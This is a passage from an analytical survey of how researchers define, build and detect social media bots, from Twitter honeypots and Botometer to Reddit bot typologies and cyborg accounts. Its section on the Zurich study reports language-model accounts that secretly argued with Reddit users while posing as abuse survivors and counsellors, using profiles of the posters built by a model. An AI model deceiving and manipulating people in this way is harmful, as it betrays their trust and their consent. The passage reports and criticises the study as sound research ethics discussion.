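These accounts could be hard to spot by how much they posted, because they averaged only four tweets a day. Lee and colleagues assumed that their operators were trying to avoid suspension. The accounts were much easier to spot by their connections, since they followed more than 2,000 accounts on average. Many also repeatedly followed and dropped people, presumably to keep the number they followed in balance with their number of followers. Using such evidence, the team's best classifier, a program that learns to sort accounts from labelled examples, separated 22,223 caught accounts from 19,276 randomly chosen ones with 98% accuracy.

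The honeypots caught spammers, but they could not show whether an account was automated. Lee, Caverlee and Webb had already tried decoys on MySpace and Twitter in *Uncovering Social Spammers*. When they applied their classifier to a sample of other Twitter accounts, only about 20% of the roughly 60 accounts it flagged as spammers were programs posting through the API. The sample was small, but the result suggests that spammers and automated accounts overlapped much less than the word "spambot" implies. Later researchers nevertheless treated the accounts caught by honeypots as bots.

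The method also catches only accounts that approach strangers. The Russian accounts linked mostly to one another, so a decoy might never have encountered them. An amplifier that only reposts one politician would also have no reason to follow a decoy.

### Fifty posts a day

A simpler approach is to count posts. Between 5 and 12 June 2016, Howard and Kollanyi (2016) collected about 1.5 million tweets on Britain's EU membership referendum for *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit*. They classed an account as using "heavy automation" if it posted at least 50 times a day, which they measured as 350 or more tweets over the collection period. Among the tweets they classified by side, these accounts produced 179,083 of 1,278,410, or 14%.

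The rule suits amplifiers, which often do little except post. The most active accounts on the two sides, @ivoteLeave and @ivotestay, wrote nothing new and mechanically reposted messages from their own camps. Howard and Kollanyi looked closely at the ten busiest accounts and were almost certain that seven were bots. Two others seemed to be bots with a little human help, and the UK Independence Party ran the remaining one, probably with some automation.

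They acknowledged that the rule could misclassify accounts. Very active people might reach 50 posts a day, especially if they only repost what they see, and a bot waiting for instructions might hardly post. "Heavy automation" also covers people who use scheduling software, so the number of accounts in that category was not strictly a count of bots.

Other writers have dropped these qualifications. Howard and Kollanyi also reported that fewer than 2,000 accounts, each with at least 100 referendum tweets in the week, produced 32% of the traffic, but they added that most of these accounts were not necessarily bots. *Characterizing Long-Running Political Phenomena on Social Media* (2019) attributes almost a third of all content to political bots, citing a study of the referendum, and the Social Science Research Council review gives about 30% as the automated share. Howard and Kollanyi's abstract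 makes this mistake easy because it lists the figure among its findings about political bots. Their rule for automation gives a share less than half as large.

The rule works badly on the best-known earlier cases. The Massachusetts accounts each sent about 103 tweets in 138 minutes before Twitter stopped them, which is fast but well short of the rule's threshold of 350 in a week. In Russia, the totals in Thomas and colleagues' study work out at about 8.5 tweets a day for each bot and about 21 for each ordinary user in the same discussion, so sorting accounts by frequency would have put more suspicion on the protesters and their opponents than on the bots. The rule would also have missed the honeypot accounts, which sent four tweets a day, and most bought followers.

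First Draft's *Reporting on a new age of digital astroturfing*, a guide for journalists, acknowledges that the 50-post rule sometimes flags prolific journalists but defends counting posts. It argues that a campaign needs many posts to be worth running, and that getting them from a few accounts that post often is much cheaper than from many accounts that each post a little, so frequent posting is a good place to start looking.

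This is a reasonable defence of using the rule to find suspects for someone to check, and Howard and Kollanyi's ten busiest accounts support it. It is a weak reason to count bots with the rule, which may miss most of them. The argument about cost also depends on the price of accounts. The attackers in Russia apparently bought theirs from a supplier with nearly a million in stock, and could afford to have each one post very little.

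## The bot as an account that passes for a human user

Some of the spammers that Lee and colleagues caught with decoys posted small talk between their advertisements, apparently to look like ordinary users. In the same year, security researchers at the University of British Columbia made this kind of disguise the defining feature of a bot. *The Socialbot Network* (Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2011) defines a socialbot as software that controls an account on a social network and can perform basic activities such as posting a message or sending a friend request. A spambot or an account that openly posts weather forecasts can do that too, but a socialbot is also "designed to be stealthy", meaning "able to pass itself off as a human being".

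A bot can be designed to pass for human and still fail, so design and success are separate requirements. *Design and analysis of a social botnet* (2013), a journal article by the same researchers, requires only that the bot be designed to pass, either by copying what real users do or by simulating a user with artificial intelligence. It also extends the definition to accounts that the operator has hijacked, which pass very easily because a real person built the profile and made the friends.

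### The standard definition, phrase by phrase

In what became the standard definition, Ferrara and colleagues describe social bots as algorithms that post and interact on social media, "trying to emulate and possibly alter" human behaviour. Nearly every phrase in this definition leaves it unclear whether some accounts count as social bots.

A "computer algorithm" is a program, not an account, but researchers tend to switch between the two when they define social bots. When the same five researchers introduced their bot detector in *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016), they wrote in one sentence that a social bot is an algorithm and is "also known as a sybil account."

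The program has to produce content "automatically", so purchased followers that never post fall outside the definition. Reposting is a borderline case because the content is someone else's. It matters in practice because the bots in Ferrara and colleagues' comparison reposted more than people did and wrote fewer tweets of their own.

The program also has to interact with humans on social media. This excludes phone assistants and, read strictly, feeds that post headlines but never reply. However, bots can do damage without much human contact. Ferrara and colleagues describe a campaign in which bots made it look as if people were having a lively discussion about Cynk, a small technology company. Automatic trading programs detected the posts and bought the stock, whose value rose 200-fold, to $5 billion, before trading stopped.

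The phrase "trying to emulate" requires only an attempt at imitation, so a clumsy fake counts as much as a good one. Ferrara and colleagues don't apply this requirement consistently. Their examples of harmless social bots are news feeds and companies' automatic replies to customers, and neither has to pretend to be a person. They also cite a study of a Syrian botnet that was active on Twitter for 35 weeks and seems to have been meant more to draw attention to irrelevant material than to look human.

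The phrase "possibly alter" doesn't exclude any bots from the definition. It could mean that some bots try to change people's behaviour and others don't, or that all of them try and only some succeed. Its main effect is to make influence part of the definition, so a reader who learns that an account is a social bot may assume it was influencing somebody.

### Imitation crossed with intent

Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, reviewed how researchers were using the term "social bot". They searched three databases for peer-reviewed papers in English about bots on social media and kept 103 that concerned bots running accounts. Many of the papers defined social bots as bots that mimic people. One, on Venezuelan politics, counted any program that posts or sends messages on its own. Fifty-two of the papers described bots or their behaviour as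 "malicious", and 20 called useful bots "benign".

Stieglitz and colleagues concluded that the literature distinguished bots in two independent ways, by their purpose and by whether they imitate people. They classified bots in both ways and added a neutral category of intent for bots that are neither harmful nor useful.

| | Malicious | Neutral | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| High imitation (social bots) | Astroturfing bots, which fake grassroots support | Humorous bots, which compose jokes | Chatbots that answer customers' questions |
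| Low or no imitation | Spam bots that post near-identical messages | Nonsense bots | News bots and earthquake-warning bots |

Stieglitz and colleagues count only the bots in the top row as social bots. They use "social" to mean behaving like a person with whom one could interact, so running an account on social media is not enough. Their definition excludes crude spam bots, whereas Grimme and colleagues include spam bots under their umbrella term.

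Stieglitz and colleagues classify some bots oddly. They say that social bots pretend to be human, but they also observe that humorous bots don't hide what they are and often announce it in their profiles. Their chatbot example comes from a study they also cite for bots that follow simple keyword rules and make little effort to seem human. The problem is that the imitation row in their classification covers both writing like a person and claiming to be one. A labelled joke bot writes like a person but doesn't claim to be one, and only the claim deceives anybody.

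Bots can cause harm that their makers did not intend. Ferrara and colleagues report that after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, false accusations circulated widely on Twitter, mostly because bots automatically reposted messages without checking them. Many such bots would count as benign if classified by intent.

The review also found few papers on neutral or benign social bots. Stieglitz and colleagues leave open whether this is because few such bots exist or because researchers are less interested in them.

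### Experiments in passing

If a socialbot is an account that can pass for a person, the most direct way to study one is to build it and see whether people accept it. Boshmaf and colleagues ran 102 bots on Facebook for eight weeks in 2011, 49 with male profiles and 53 with female ones. They created the accounts by hand, because automating that step would have meant paying a business that breaks CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. Each bot posted random quotations as status updates. The bots also befriended one another at the start, so that none would appear to have no friends.

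They then sent friend requests to 5,053 Facebook users picked at random, at a rate of 25 a day per bot. Of these users, 976 accepted, or 19.3%. The female profiles did better than the male ones, with 22.3% against 15.9%. Next, the bots dropped their connections to each other and spent six weeks approaching friends of the people who had accepted. This time 1,921 of 3,517 users accepted, or 54.6%, and the rate rose with the number of mutual friends to as much as 80%. (The paper's overall total of 3,055 acceptances is somewhat higher than the two stages add up to.)

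Facebook blocked only 20 of the 102 accounts, all because users had flagged them as spam. In an earlier pilot, it blocked 93% of 15 accounts that neither posted status updates nor befriended each other. This is good evidence that even shallow imitation protects a bot, although the pilot was small. The team also used the pilot to work out how many requests a day it could safely send, so those accounts may also have sent requests at a different rate.

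The acceptance rates are weaker evidence that people took the bots for human, because accepting a request takes one click, no bot had to hold a conversation, and the researchers did not ask anyone what they had believed. Among the randomly chosen users, those with more friends were more likely to accept, which suggests that some people accept nearly everybody. Whether people were fooled hardly matters to an attacker, because accepting a request can expose personal data either way. Before the experiment, the bots' operators could see email addresses for 2.4% of the people who became the bots' friends, and afterwards they could see 71.8%.

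In February 2011, a group called the Web Ecology Project ran a contest on Twitter in which bots had to get people to talk to them. *Socialbots* (Hwang, Pearce and Nanis, 2012) includes an account by two members of the winning team. The three teams had the same 500 users as targets. A team earned one point for each target who followed its main bot and three for each tweet in which a target mentioned it, and lost 15 points if Twitter disabled the bot. The bots ran for two weeks without human help, except for one day in the middle when the teams could change their code.

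The winning bot, "James M. Titus", posted cat pictures to a blog and tweeted short rants from a prepared list. In the second week it also sent targets random questions. When a target replied, the bot waited a couple of hours to make odd replies less suspicious, then answered with a stock phrase such as "sweet as" or "right on baby!" Some of these exchanges went back and forth half a dozen times. Its makers thought it escaped suspicion because tweets are short and James wasn't selling anything.

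James finished with 701 points, against 183 and 170 for the other two bots, which had tried to behave more realistically. The last-place bot had the most followers among the targets, 119 to James's 107, but James won on mentions, with 198. Some of those came from people who doubted that James was human. The last-place team had set up an account called @botcops to warn the targets that James seemed to be a bot, and each time someone asked James about it, James's team earned three points. The contest therefore measured attention more than successful disguise.

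Hwang, Pearce and Nanis later tested whether bots could change how people connect with each other. Communications of the ACM's *Researchers Use Social Bots To Expand Twitter Networks and Influence People* reports that they followed 2,700 Twitter users for 33 days without bots, then put one bot into each of nine groups of 300 users for 21 days. New connections among the users rose 43%, from 626 a day to 901. Every group got a bot at the same time, so the study can't separate the bots' effect from anything else that changed in those weeks. In 2012 Hwang's company helped run another contest, in which people designed bots by filling in a web form. IFTF's *Social Bot Competition 2012* (2012), a blog post by one participant, describes designing a bot this way as easier than opening a Facebook account.

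### The Zurich study on Reddit

The program behind James Titus did not have to say anything relevant, but by 2024 language models could argue about almost any topic. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested them on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing gives its author a "delta" to show publicly that it changed their mind at least somewhat.

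The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment by researchers who asked to remain anonymous. From November 2024 to March 2025, they replied to 1,061 posts through semi-automated accounts without saying that AI had written the replies. They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a model further trained on comments that had won deltas.

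For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and the account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes. Because people reviewed every comment, these accounts were strictly speaking cyborgs, but the models wrote all the text and readers had no way of knowing this.

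More than half of the posts were later deleted, which left 478 to analyse. The personalized replies won a delta 18% of the time, the generic replies 17%, and the community-aligned replies 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments on the forum. The personalized replies did better than 99% of the forum's regular commenters.

The random assignment allows a fair comparison between the three kinds of AI reply. Replies that copied the community's style were the least persuasive, which matters for a definition based on imitation, and knowing the poster's personal details made almost no difference. The comparison with human replies is less reliable because the researchers didn't randomly assign those replies and had to drop many posts. Since no condition disclosed that the accounts were AI, the study can't show whether passing for human made their arguments more persuasive.

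The researchers reported that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because members may ordinarily have hesitated to voice such suspicions. The forum's moderators had to reassure members, in a public statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), that discussing the fake accounts there would not break Rule 3. According to the statement, Reddit's administrators had already removed some of the accounts for breaking the site's terms, so not all of them got past the platform.

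Many of the replies used invented personal histories. According to the moderators, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape at 15. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reprints the prompt given to the model for profiling posters, which included the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

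### Why the researchers withdrew it

Swissinfo reports that a researcher presented the project to the university's ethics committee for the arts and social sciences in April 2024, as one of four studies and the only one involving AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the researchers later acknowledged breaking this rule, arguing that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators say the researchers also switched from the "values based arguments" that the committee had seen to personalized ones without consulting it again.

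The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. The ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator but replied that it couldn't legally stop publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important. The moderators made the affair public in late April. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish. That may be true, but they had still planned to publish before the public outcry and the legal threat. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers also apologized to the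 forum's members.

### Deception as a research method

Defining a bot as an account that people take for human encourages studies that deceive people, because telling them the account is a bot would spoil the experiment. Boshmaf and colleagues argued that realistic experiments with minimal risk are the only reliable way to find out whether an attack would work. The Zurich researchers said that disclosure would have made their study unfeasible. Researchers who define bots as bulk senders have less reason to deceive anyone, since there are plenty to observe.

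Boshmaf and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board, encrypted their data and deleted it afterwards. In describing these precautions, they don't mention asking users for consent or telling them later. The experiment also affected people who had never dealt with the bots. Once the bots had friends, they could read the birth dates of 53.8% of the more than one million friends of those friends, up from 4.5%.

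Hwang and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that bots posing as people raise unsettled questions about deception. They thought such bots might also do good, for example by reconnecting quarrelling groups or correcting false rumours.

Critics of the Zurich study were much harsher. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab argues that the study harmed the forum, which can't work if members no longer trust that they are talking to people. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. Another reply, Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded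 by a person*, argues that the speaker's identity matters even if the argument is good, because people can ask a human what they want and judge their motives, which they can't do with a program.

Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, compare this kind of research to medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Researchers who run such trials must, among other things, show that no other method would answer the question, obtain informed consent, and protect third parties. Sen and colleagues accept that an ethics board can sometimes waive consent, for instance if the risk is minimal, the research would otherwise be impracticable, and participants receive an explanation afterwards where appropriate. The Zurich researchers' defence resembles this exception. Whether it succeeds depends mostly on the risk, which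 the university considered minimal and Fiesler did not.

Other designs avoid passing a program off as a person, but they answer somewhat different questions. Tangermann (2025), in *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot*, describes a University of Amsterdam simulation in which chatbots were the only users. With no human users, it deceived nobody, but it also can't show whether people would be fooled. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36.

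Kalla's participants did not know that the chatbot they were using was trying to persuade them, whereas the Reddit posters had asked for persuasion without knowing that it would come from a program. Kalla's results suggest that the Zurich replies may have done so well partly because their readers had invited arguments. If so, the same accounts might be much less persuasive elsewhere on social media.

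### Turning the definition into a score

Most researchers want to identify existing bots rather than build their own. In May 2014 Indiana University released a free tool to help with this called BotOrNot, which it later renamed Botometer. A user enters the name of a Twitter account, and the tool collects the account's recent tweets and tweets that mention it, then calculates how bot-like the account looks. By early 2016 it had handled more than a million requests.

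Davis and colleagues explain that the tool computes more than 1,000 features, or measurable properties, of each account, in six classes. Network features describe who reposts and mentions whom, and which hashtags appear together. User features come from the profile, such as its language and creation date. Friend features summarize the account's contacts, such as their typical number of followers. Temporal features include the posting rate and the gaps between tweets. Content features cover wording, such as how often nouns and verbs occur, and sentiment features cover emotional tone.

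BotOrNot combines these features with a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees and pools their results. Each tree sorts accounts through a series of tests on their features, and the program learns these tests from labeled examples. BotOrNot has seven of these classifiers, one for each class of features and one for the overall score, so an account might score 81% on its user features and only 40% on its network features.

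On its labelled examples, BotOrNot reached an AUC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen bot would score higher than a randomly chosen human 95% of the time. The AUC is not the percentage of accounts the tool labels correctly. Davis and colleagues warn that the figure probably overestimates current performance because the examples were old.

The tool's training examples matter more than its method. It was trained on about 15,000 accounts that Lee and colleagues' decoys had caught in 2009 and 2010, and on 16,000 accounts labelled as legitimate. Davis and colleagues call the 15,000 "manually verified social bots". The researchers had defined social bots by their imitation of people, but the accounts they used as examples were spammers, whether or not they were automated. Their 2016 paper repeats the earlier definition almost word for word but leaves out the part about emulating people.

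The score is therefore best read as a measure of what Davis and colleagues call "similarity to the known characteristics of social bots". Although it is given as a percentage, it is not the probability that an account is a bot. Nearly half of the training accounts were bots. If bots are rarer than that on Twitter, an account with a given score is less likely to be a bot than one with the same score in the training data. The score also doesn't measure deception, since an account labelled as automated that posts a headline every hour may score higher than a well-disguised bot. Researchers who want to count bots still have to choose a threshold, and some of the accounts above it will belong to people.

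### The bots that pass too well

A more basic difficulty is that if a bot is defined as an account that passes for a human, a detector will find only the bots that pass badly and count the rest as people. Taken literally, "able to pass itself off as a human being" even implies that an account stops being a socialbot once somebody recognizes it. Ferrara and colleagues' phrase "trying to emulate" avoids this contradiction but not the practical problem, which training can make worse. Any well-disguised bots among the 16,000 "legitimate" accounts would have trained BotOrNot to classify their behaviour as human.

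Ferrara and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how many social bots there were, that researchers might have seen only a small fraction of them, and that feature-based tools could not yet detect cyborgs or hacked accounts. *Growing Bot Security* (2016) attributes bots' success at evading detection to basic scripts that adapt to the data platforms make public, rather than to any intelligence.

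The problem is less severe if passing depends on who is looking and what they can see. A bot that fools its followers may still be detectable from records that only the platform has. Ferrara and colleagues describe a detector at the Chinese network Renren that used records of what people clicked. Real users spent relatively more time sending messages and looking at photos, while fake accounts spent more time collecting profiles and befriending people. An operator who knew this could make a program browse photos too, but that takes extra effort. Ferrara and colleagues expected the race between bots and detectors to end only when detection makes deception difficult enough.

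Other detectors relied on evidence that turned out to be easy to fake. Some assumed that false accounts have few links to real users, or that an account that interacts with legitimate users must itself be legitimate. Boshmaf and colleagues' bots undermined both assumptions by befriending thousands of real users.

The experiment by Boshmaf and colleagues also shows how a researcher can estimate the number of bots that a detector misses. They knew they had released 102 bots, so they could say that Facebook had failed to block 82 of them. A researcher who only observes accounts doesn't know the total. Studies that deceive people are therefore among the few that can measure how well detection works against disguised accounts, which makes it harder to settle the ethical question by ruling such studies out.

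Platforms face the same difficulty when they ask users to prove that they are human. According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), Reddit asks for proof only when it already suspects that an account is automated, so accounts that arouse no suspicion are never tested.

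## The bot as any automated account

Some researchers define a bot only by how the account is run, which avoids the problems of a definition based on disguise. They count any account operated by software as a bot, whether or not it fools anyone and whatever its owner wants.

### Why leave out purpose?

The main argument is that the same software can do good or harm. With a few changed lines, the greeting bot that Grimme and colleagues built could report the weather or confront strangers with a political statement. Ng and Carley (2025) argue in *What is a Social Media Bot?* that a bot is an algorithm and therefore neither good nor bad, so the way people use it should be judged separately. They object to definitions that require malice because many bots are used for good, such as @CoronaUpdateBot in their own data, which posted public health information.

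An account's purpose can also change. *The Dual Personas of Social Media Bots* (Ng and Carley, 2025) cites accounts that posted about food before they called for violence during the 2021 conflict between India and Pakistan over Kashmir. If malice were part of the definition, these accounts would have become bots only when they began calling for violence, even if the same program had run them all along.

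Gorwa and Guilbeault make a similar argument about policy. Researchers designed a system of bots to help activists in Latin America organize against corruption, but the same features would be just as useful to a foreign government. A rule against the software would stop both. Gorwa and Guilbeault also describe ImpostorBuster, a Twitter bot built to fight antisemitism, which Twitter removed while leaving up the hate-speech accounts it was fighting. They suspect that users who wanted it gone flagged it and that Twitter's systems then removed it automatically for something like posting too fast, without anyone considering its purpose.

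The ImpostorBuster case supports the neutral definition but also shows a risk in using it. A rule based only on automation treats useful and harmful bots alike, so somebody still has to judge how the bots are used once they have been found.

Researchers who study deception may reasonably want a narrower term, like the "social bot" of Stieglitz and colleagues, which has to imitate people. Weather feeds, for example, are of little use in finding out whether voters are being fooled. But the narrower group is easier to study as part of a larger one, because a researcher who starts with all automated accounts can pick out the deceptive ones afterwards and report how common they are.

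### Three versions

Grimme and colleagues based their umbrella definition on the one by Ferrara and colleagues, which they found slightly too narrow. They dropped its restriction to social media and its reference to emulating and altering people's behaviour. Under their definition, a bot must have a goal, but it can be any goal, good or bad. The bot must also act autonomously, "agent-like", though a person may steer part of what it does. Grimme and colleagues don't say how much steering is compatible with autonomy.

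Gorwa and Guilbeault think bots vary and change too much for a definitive scheme, so instead of defining the term they recommend asking three questions about any particular bot.

One question is about structure, or how the technology works. This includes whether the program uses the platform's API or imitates clicks in a browser, whether it follows fixed rules or learns, and whether a person takes part. The most basic question is whether software runs the account at all. Gorwa and Guilbeault cite a 2017 experiment whose author called his accounts bots although he controlled them by hand.

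Another question is about function, or what the bot can do. It may run an account, hold a conversation or send the same message to thousands of people, and it may or may not say that it is a bot. Imitating a person is therefore something a bot may or may not do, whereas other researchers require it for something to count as a bot. The last question is about use, including who benefits and how the bot affects society.

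The three questions are useful because they lead to different remedies. Most Twitter bots on sale at the time seemed to depend on the public API, so Gorwa and Guilbeault thought restricting it would probably reduce bot activity a lot, whatever the bots were for. Asking what a bot does can keep a rule against deceptive accounts from also covering search engines' crawlers or a restaurant's booking assistant. Only asking how a bot is used separates the activists from the foreign government, and that requires a political judgment. Gorwa and Guilbeault note that the government of Vietnam had pressed Facebook to remove "false accounts" that criticized it, and warn that a vague definition would let platforms remove almost anyone whose politics were unwelcome.

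A researcher can't count bots using the three questions alone, because counting also requires a rule for deciding which accounts to include.

Ng and Carley reason that a social media platform consists of users, content and relationships, so a definition of a bot should cover what it does with each. They propose that a bot is an automated account that creates, distributes, collects or processes content on social media, or that forms or dissolves relationships there. It doesn't have to do all of these. Forming a relationship can mean following, reposting or mentioning someone. Dissolving one means driving people out of a community, for instance by flooding it with hate.

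The three versions disagree about some ordinary cases. A phone assistant is a social bot for Grimme and colleagues but not for Ng and Carley, since it has no social media account. A purchased follower that never posts is a bot for Ng and Carley, because following is a relationship. Ng and Carley also count programs that collect data, such as those that download social media posts in bulk. Gorwa and Guilbeault want to keep these programs separate from social bots, because the programs don't interact with anyone in public.

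Ng and Carley's definition is broad because they aim to cover every kind of bot. Without the word "automated", it would describe nearly everything that users do on social media, so only that word distinguishes bots from people. They say that any kind of model can do the automating, but not how much of an account's activity has to be automatic.

The definition is also difficult to apply, because rules for recognizing bots can also fit people. In *The Dual Personas*, Ng and Carley sort bots into 15 types, such as announcers, amplifiers and news bots, with simple rules for recognizing each one. They tried the rules on about a million tweets on coronavirus vaccines from December 2020. Their example of a "bridging bot", which connects groups of users, is a tweet in which a self-described molecular biologist at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases tags six people. Their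 example of an "information correction bot" is @FactCheck telling a user that it has put a question to several experts. Both tweets read as though a person wrote them. The rules for these two types look for tagging, negation and links to fact-checking sites, none of which is evidence of automation.

### Eighteen definitions compared

Ng and Carley quote 18 earlier academic definitions, published from 2016 to 2024, and note which of four elements each contains: automation, mimicry of people, what the bot does with content, and how it interacts with others. The table below counts these elements based on the wording of the definitions.

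| Year | Definitions | Automation | Imitation | Content | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2018 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2021–22 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 18 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A few entries are debatable. One definition from 2024 mentions only "artificial agents that infiltrate social media", which implies automation and perhaps disguise. A second, from 2020, refers to "inauthentic" accounts, which might count as imitation. A third, also from 2024, mentions retweeting, which might count as distributing content.

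Automation is the only element that all 18 definitions share, and nine of them contain none of the other three elements. This is good support for treating automation as the core of the concept. Imitation appears in three of the six definitions from 2016 and 2018, but in only two of the 12 from 2020 onwards. Researchers may have been losing interest in imitation, but Ng and Carley list only some of the recent definitions, and a slightly different selection might not show the pattern.

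The change is clearer for partial automation. None of the six earlier definitions mentions it, but four of the later 12 do, with phrases such as "controlled in part by" software and "partially or fully automated". A definition from 2022 instead requires control by algorithms "rather than human users".

The quotations only modestly support Ng and Carley's complaint about malice. Two of the 18 use the word "malicious", and a third mentions manipulating public opinion. Most of the others are already neutral about purpose.

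They also quote five definitions from government agencies and companies. Three of these, from the US Department of Homeland Security, its cybersecurity agency and Cloudflare, mention imitation. Organizations that warn the public about fake accounts have reason to care about disguise.

### Bots that Reddit users recognize

Most of the studies behind these definitions used Twitter. Reddit is a useful check because automated accounts there often announce themselves. When one of them comments, users may reply "good bot" or "bad bot", and two websites have tallied these votes. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, studied the 3,389 accounts with at least ten votes. Their study in effect defines a bot as an account that people publicly recognize as one.

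They collected everything these accounts had posted and described each account by features such as the time between posts, the number of communities it posted in, the range of its vocabulary, and how often users summoned it by name or with a command. Software then grouped similar accounts into 18 types. Some types focus on a subject, such as gaming, technology or politics, while others do a job, such as moderating a community or carrying out a small task on request. The types overlap a good deal, scoring 0.245 on a measure of distinctness where 1 would mean perfectly separate.

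Hardly any of these accounts would count as bots under a definition that requires deception. The earliest one in the data dates from December 2005, six months after Reddit launched. Most of the types had appeared by 2016, and none has died out. Some accounts imitated people without misleading anyone. Around 2020, for example, programs built on the language model GPT-2 conversed in communities such as r/SubSimulatorGPT2, imitating the users of particular forums.

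Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses other bots. A covert bot may disappear before it collects ten votes, and a bot that only reads posts, sends private messages or hands out awards never gets any. The Zurich researchers' accounts, which they say nobody openly identified as AI, would almost certainly be missing too. The study therefore misses the covert bots that Boshmaf's definition was written for and covers roughly the ones that definition excludes.

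These gaps affect the study's main trend, in which the number of active bots peaked during the pandemic and has fallen since early 2022. Sun and colleagues warn that the fall doesn't show a decline in automation, since language models may have made bots harder for users to notice.

The result also depends on whether the count includes AutoModerator, Reddit's own moderation program. The number of comments by bots has fallen only if it is excluded. AutoModerator has posted more than 600 million comments since 2015, and Sun and colleagues leave it out of most of their analyses because it is so active. But it is an automated account by any definition in this section, so the neutral definition gives no reason to leave it out.

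### Cyborgs

A definition based on automation is easy to apply to AutoModerator or to a person who types every post, but many accounts are somewhere in between. In *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* (2010), Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues called these accounts "cyborgs", meaning bot-assisted humans or human-assisted bots. Their typical cyborg is someone who tweets occasionally and also runs a program that posts headlines from a favourite news site.

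Chu and colleagues collected data on 512,407 Twitter accounts in late 2009 and labelled samples of them by hand as human, bot or cyborg. They read each account's tweets, usually 60 or more. They took original and specific remarks, such as a complaint about a baseball team's pitcher, as evidence of a person, and duplicate tweets, automatic updates, spam links and mass following as evidence of a bot. If they found evidence of both, they called the account a cyborg. They didn't set a minimum for either kind of evidence, and they discarded accounts they found too hard to classify. They kept 1,000 accounts of each type to train their classifier and another 3,000 to test it.

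In these samples, cyborgs tweeted more than either humans or bots. Many belonged to companies, which posted automatic updates all day and had employees answer customers from time to time. Bots tweeted less than humans overall because many were inactive for long periods or had been suspended. Cyborgs posted about 31% of their tweets through Twitterfeed, which posts headlines automatically, and 23% through Twitter's website, where people usually type their tweets.

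The classifier that Chu and colleagues built relied partly on timing. It measured the entropy of the gaps between tweets, which is low if each gap is easy to predict from the ones before it and high if the gaps are irregular. A program that posts every hour has very low entropy. The measure includes a correction for short records, which can make gaps look more predictable than they are because a sequence that occurs only once has only one recorded continuation. The classifier combined entropy with other evidence, such as the share of tweets containing links, into a score for each of the three categories, and chose the category with the highest score. It learned how to weigh the evidence from the hand-labelled accounts, so its distinction between cyborgs and bots depended on the labellers' judgments.

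In their 2025 typology, Ng and Carley identify cyborgs differently, as accounts that a bot detector often reclassifies, with large changes in score. This makes sense if a person and a program take turns posting. But a detector could also reclassify an account because it has few posts to analyze, or because the person started posting about something new, and the method can't easily distinguish these accounts from cyborgs.

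Gorwa and Guilbeault give cases that are hard to classify even when all the facts are known. Many people have used TweetDeck, a program for managing Twitter accounts, to schedule tweets that they write themselves and the software sends. Chu and colleagues treated TweetDeck as a tool that needs a person, and found that it was the second most common way for humans to tweet. If scheduling made someone a cyborg, many ordinary users might be cyborgs.

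News organizations also automate posts, on a larger scale. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether an account like the BBC's, which tweets automatically with occasional human oversight, is a bot or a cyborg. Ng and Carley call the regional accounts of the Australian network 7News bots because they repost the main account's global stories at the same time. Those accounts also carry regional news, which journalists presumably write.

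During the 2017 British general election, some people let software post political messages from their real profiles. The owners had real friends on these accounts and agreed with what the software posted. Calling the accounts fake seems wrong, but they were certainly automated part of the time. A hijacked account might look exactly the same to its followers, though its owner never gave permission.

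### Why nobody has set a threshold

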